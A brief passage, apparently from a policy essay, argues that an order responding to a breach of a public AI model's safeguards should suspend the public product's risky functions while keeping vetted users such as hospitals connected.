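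Somebody might find a way around the safeguards on the developer's public model a month after the hospitals get access. In June the hospitals would have lost their model along with everyone else. An order aimed at the threat would suspend the public product's risky functions first and leave checked users connected unless the evidence involved them. In the opening example, checked security staff accounted for only about a quarter of one per cent of the threat, so cutting off the hospitals as well would gain very little and would take the tool away when they most needed it.
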